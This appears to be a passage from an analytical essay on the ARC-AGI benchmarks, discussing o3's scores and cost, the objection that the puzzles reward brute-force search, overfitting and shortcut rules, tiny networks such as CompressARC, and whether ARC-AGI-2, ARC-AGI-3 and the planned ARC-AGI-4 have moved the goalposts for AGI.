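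Testing the o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 is only a partial substitute for that test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that this was a different model, which was adapted for chat, accepted images as input, and had less computing power at test time. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, although its training data probably included some of them from the internet.

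The released model scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium it answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so a complete run could have scored at most 60%. At the high setting it answered only 37 tasks, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

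The medium score was about 23 points below the preview's score on its small run. The lack of ARC training could explain some of the gap, but so could the reduced computing power or the change of model. Even so, a commercial model without special training on ARC roughly matched the best contest entries of 2024, without retraining on each task or using a separate program to test thousands of candidates.

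### Cost and trial and error

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, so even o3's small run cost about five times as much as paying a person. Mitchell at first called the large run brute force and wrote that it defeated ARC's original purpose. She later preferred "heuristic search", because a trained model chooses which lines of thought to write rather than trying everything.

The high cost of running o3 is a practical drawback, and the organisers responded by requiring every reported result to include its cost. The expense is less damaging to Chollet's claim that o3 adapts, because under his 2019 definition a system that is expensive to run can still be efficient if it learns a rule from three examples. He also expected the cost to fall quickly.

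Pfister and Jud (2025) raise a broader objection in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that every ARC rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring a shape, so a solver can succeed by testing an enormous number of combinations on the demonstration pairs before it answers. Most problems outside mathematics and games don't allow this. A wrong attempt can do damage, as when someone presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine and spoils the drink, and nobody supplies a list of operations to combine in an unfamiliar situation. Pfister and Jud conclude that o3 owes its score to stored knowledge and computing power, not intelligence, and that its method cannot lead to AGI.

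Their description of ARC is plausible, and the success of brute-force program search in earlier contests supports it. Their description of o3 is much weaker because it relies on Chollet's guess that o3 explores "an enormous number of paths through program space", which they quote as fact.

The small run makes it unlikely that o3 succeeded mainly through massive trial and error. If o3 spent only 500 tokens on each idea, it could try about 110 ideas in a 56,000-token sample and fewer than 700 in six samples. Greenblatt's system needed about 8,000 programs per task to reach a much lower score in his own tests. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *o3* similarly argued that money alone could not explain o3's success, because it far outscored o1 with only six samples.

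Another commenter there made a version of the objection that does not depend on how o3 works. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by examining 200 million moves per second, but the same approach failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply faster. If ARC is more like chess and ordinary life is more like Go, a method that solves ARC may still fail elsewhere. The comparison casts doubt on what ARC measures but not on o3's ability to solve new ARC tasks.

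### Whose forecast did o3 bear out?

In June 2024, Patel had said that some of his friends expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed with Chollet that scaling was not enough and that a model also needed System 2, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. But they thought this would be "relatively straightforward" to add by using reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning traces that turn out to be correct. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, but that his intuition was the opposite. He said that scaling up memory was the easy part and that System 2 was "the very hard and unobvious part".

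o3 bears out Patel's friends on this point. They named roughly the method that OpenAI later described, and expected it to arrive within two years. o1-preview came out after three months and o3's scores after six. Chollet was right that larger models alone would not be enough, but his opponents had already granted that.

One possible defense of Chollet is that the hard work was already under way in secret. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion pointed to reports of an OpenAI reasoning project from November 2023, so the problem took longer to solve than the release dates suggest. This supports the claim that the problem was "hard", but not that it was "unobvious", since Patel's friends had already identified the approach. o3 did not settle whether their forecast of AGI was right.

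Whether o3 also proved Chollet wrong to doubt that an LLM would reach 80% within a year depends on whether it is an LLM. Willison doubted that it "even qualifies as an LLM any more", and Mitchell described it as a system that incorporates one. But Willison was responding to Chollet's account of the search, which now looks doubtful, and OpenAI's own researchers call o3 a language model. Chollet also used the term broadly in June, when he counted Jack Cole's system among the "LLM approaches" although it retrains itself on every task. o3 is closer to an ordinary LLM than Cole's system is.

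By that standard, the large run proved Chollet's scepticism wrong after about half the period he had been asked about, though the small run scored below 80%. Training on 300 published tasks is also very different from the mass training he had called cheating. Knoop's forecast about the prize was correct, because no contest entry reached 85%.

The scaling claim is harder to judge. o3 adapted with its weights frozen, so the claim holds only if static inference means answering directly, without a long chain of thought. Some readers accused Chollet of protecting his thesis by declaring o3 a new kind of system instead of admitting a mistake. This is partly unfair, because the organisers had already written in September, before o3 was announced, that a single inference can only reapply memorised programs, while a chain of thought lets a model combine them. Chollet also treated o3's score as a real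 advance when he could have dismissed it as the product of brute force.

The accusation is stronger against the broader claim Chollet and Knoop made in October, which covered all deep learning, including o1. Two months later, o3, a model from the same series as o1 with more of the same kind of training, passed the target score. In his December report, Chollet explains why o3 succeeded where GPT-4 had failed, but does not mention that he had recently expected all deep learning to fail.

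## Whether a high ARC score shows adaptation to new tasks

By November 2026, the original puzzles were no longer much use for testing commercial models. ARC Prize's results page lists models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, above the 97% and 98% scored by the two people who tested the private set. Such scores could support the claim that a high score shows adaptation to new tasks, or confirm Chollet's old worry about shortcuts, depending on how the models got them.

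### Familiarity with ARC

In *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers themselves argue that models now overfit ARC without having seen the hidden tasks. Hiding the tasks stops a model from memorising the answers, but a reasoning model can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it knows. A model that knows many public puzzles can therefore solve hidden ones if they are similar enough. The organisers could not tell whether the labs had caused this overfitting on purpose.

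When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented each puzzle as rows of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning on one task included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches ARC's colour code. The digits themselves don't indicate colours, so the model had almost certainly learned the code from ARC material in its training data.

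The colour code is the same in every ARC task, so recognising it doesn't reveal a new task's rule. Recognising it could still help, because the solver would know to look for objects, symmetry and counting, and could ignore most other kinds of pattern. Some of this help is legitimate, since the organisers published the training tasks to teach those concepts. They say they cannot measure how much the extra familiarity adds to scores.

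Researchers could estimate how far a high ARC score shows adaptation to new tasks by giving models the same puzzles in an unfamiliar encoding. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments which suggest that models overfit to the digits normally used to encode the puzzles, on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

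All this weakens the shortcut claim but doesn't refute it. Chollet's example of cheating involved hundreds of millions of puzzles made for the purpose, while the organisers now describe a mixture of broad exposure and real adaptation. They credit the models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", but add that AI reasoning depends on knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. They offer no experiment to support the claim about humans, who also reason better about subjects they know.

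### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues mainly studied how models solve puzzles. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks in ARC's format, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Its designers meant the tasks to be easy for people. The researchers gave three reasoning models one attempt per task and asked for both the grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept, fitted the demonstration pairs in some unintended way, or was wrong. They compared the results with grids and rules that online participants had produced in an earlier study.

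In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and a participant wrote that as the rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. This produced the right grid only because of which digits happened to stand for which colours.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
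|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | digits | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | digits | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | digits | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | images | 73% | about 7% |

The models in the table could run Python code. A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, but the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined.

The size of the gap between people and models is less certain than it appears in the table. About 19% of the participants' correct grids came with a missing or unclear rule. In the unlikely case that all of those grids came from unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. A more serious problem is that people saw coloured images while the models saw digits, which lend themselves to rules about numerical order. Nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts if given digits.

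When the models received the tasks as images, the pattern reversed. o3 produced the right grid on only 29.2% of tasks but stated the intended rule on 40%, so it often understood a task but failed to apply the rule correctly. A score can therefore understate a model's grasp of the concepts as well as overstate it.

A model that uses an unintended rule has still worked it out from a few new examples, so the study is poor evidence that o3 cannot adapt. It is stronger evidence against the validity claim. Chollet assumed that an ARC solver would start from the same Core Knowledge as people, but a solver that sorts colours by their code numbers relies on something else. Its rules are also less likely to work in new situations. All three models date from 2025, though, and later ones may rely less on such rules.

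### Very small networks

It is hard to tell how much of a large model's ARC score comes from adaptation and how much from stored knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* describes Liao and Gu's CompressARC, which avoids this problem by having almost no stored knowledge. It has only 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights for every puzzle. It then trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and produces one answer.

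CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. In the falling-cells task, stating that coloured cells fall and applying this to the inputs takes less information than describing the three output grids cell by cell. The shortest description that reproduces the demonstration pairs therefore tends to contain the rule, which also gives the test output. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks this way.

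The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scored 45% with 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. It holds a draft answer and a set of internal working values. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working values several times and then revises the draft. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports a similar score on the public evaluation set for a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half. That network learned from the training tasks and the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs together, and Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set.

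CompressARC is the clearest evidence that test-time training involves real adaptation, because practice on other puzzles cannot explain any of its score. But it also shows how little some ARC tasks require. It solved a fifth of the set with a network of 76,000 parameters, which nobody would expect to learn the wide range of jobs that Chollet had in mind in 2019.

The validity claim is about a human-level solver, so neither network's results refute it outright. TRM's 45% is well below the crowd workers' average on the public evaluation set, which was 60% with two attempts per task and 64% with three. Both networks also did much worse on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where TRM scored 8% and CompressARC 4%.

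Even so, narrow systems have made progress there too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program search with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, for less than a hundredth of a cent per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard.

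### ARC-AGI-2

When Chollet reported o3's results in December 2024, he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers' May 2025 paper on the new puzzles reported that the released o3 scored 3%, though this model was weaker than the preview Chollet had described. At least two members of the public solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it.

The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but lower on ARC-AGI-2, so its ability did not extend to every puzzle in the same format. But ARC-AGI-2 is harder as well as newer, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much of the earlier score came from familiarity.

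The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2, and the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on its private set. NVARC had built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and added large amounts of synthetic data. The ARChitects scored 16.53% and MindsAI 12.64%, a year after both had passed 50% on the older puzzles. Commercial systems scored higher but cost more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% when software from the company Poetiq made it refine its answers. The Poetiq version cost $31 per task, compared with $0.20 for NVARC's system.

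In December, Knoop wrote for ARC Prize (2025) that he expected such refinement to push AI reasoning further in 2026, but that AGI still needed new ideas. The organisers' January report called the remaining accuracy gap mainly an engineering problem, but said that closing the efficiency gap still needed "fundamental science and new ideas".

Both gaps closed within the year. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%. Faisal reports that four teams in that year's contest passed 85% on the private set under the offline rules, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC Grand Prize. Chen met the prize's original condition, though the top score would have won anyway because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had announced that this was the last contest to use these puzzles.

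*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs separately, then another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system ran for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than a single decisive one. That sounds more like engineering than new science, so the organisers were probably too pessimistic about efficiency, unless the better open models of 2026 count as the new idea.

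Running the contest offline on hidden tasks prevents leaks through a company's servers, but a system could still be familiar with this type of task, because ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as its predecessor and reuses 400 of its predecessor's public tasks for training. The organisers warn about overfitting on both benchmarks.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier format with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

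In these games, the agent has to find out what its actions do, and every exploratory move counts against it. This answers much of Pfister and Jud's objection that an ARC solver can test any number of combinations before committing to an answer.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. Chollet had written in February that he expected models to saturate the test in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it directly, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. Saturation took about half that time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September scores as 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to Faisal.

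In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

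The adapted score seems the fairer measure of whether a model can adapt, because a person can remember their thinking from one move to the next, and a general memory feature contains no information about any particular game. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models on equal terms. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in that setup with 81.2%.

The way these systems play also looks like adaptation. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented a shorthand to track what was happening, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. It tested hypotheses in short bursts of actions and saved the confirmed and rejected ones in files for later use. These games are the closest thing yet to the "critical mass of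 cases" that Chollet said would change his mind about LLMs. However, a lab could have practised on similar games, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone how much such practice helped.

### Has ARC moved the goalposts?

Each time AI systems have come close to beating ARC, its organisers have moved on to a harder version, so a critic can fairly ask what result would satisfy them. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize acknowledged, in a statement published by OpenAI, that Astra had in effect reached human level on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize still planned ARC-AGI-4 afterwards.

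Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". On this view, the method is to replace each beaten test with one that targets whatever gap remains. The organisers also had a good reason to replace ARC-AGI-1, because its private set had flaws, which they had reported before OpenAI announced o3.

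But this standard differs from Chollet's 2019 validity claim, that a human-level score on one test is a sign of broad ability. Under the later standard, no single test score is enough. ARC Prize's results page shows why he needed to change the standard.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
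| Muse Spark Open | October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| GPT-6.2 (adapted setup) | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first three models did far better on ARC-AGI-1 than the average crowd worker but failed almost completely at games that people can solve. Taken at face value, these results are counterexamples to the 2019 claim.

Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public games without changing its weights, by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happened. They reran games with low scores and kept the better result, but that cannot account for most of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so it hardly lacked broad ability. A defender of the claim could reply that the original setup hid what the models could do. That reply works only if the software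 around a model counts as part of the solver, and the same model scored poorly with different software.

Chollet's later standard has its own weakness, because a failure to find a new gap may only mean that the test designers have run out of ideas. But it implies an observable trend, that each new test should last less time as AI approaches AGI, and so far this has happened. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 15 months, since Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one accepts the adapted setup.

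ARC-AGI-4, which the organisers hope to launch in early 2027, may be harder to reconcile with the standard. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The organisers say AI can now work through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But if ordinary people also find the new tasks hard, AI's failure at them would not count as a gap under Chollet's definition.
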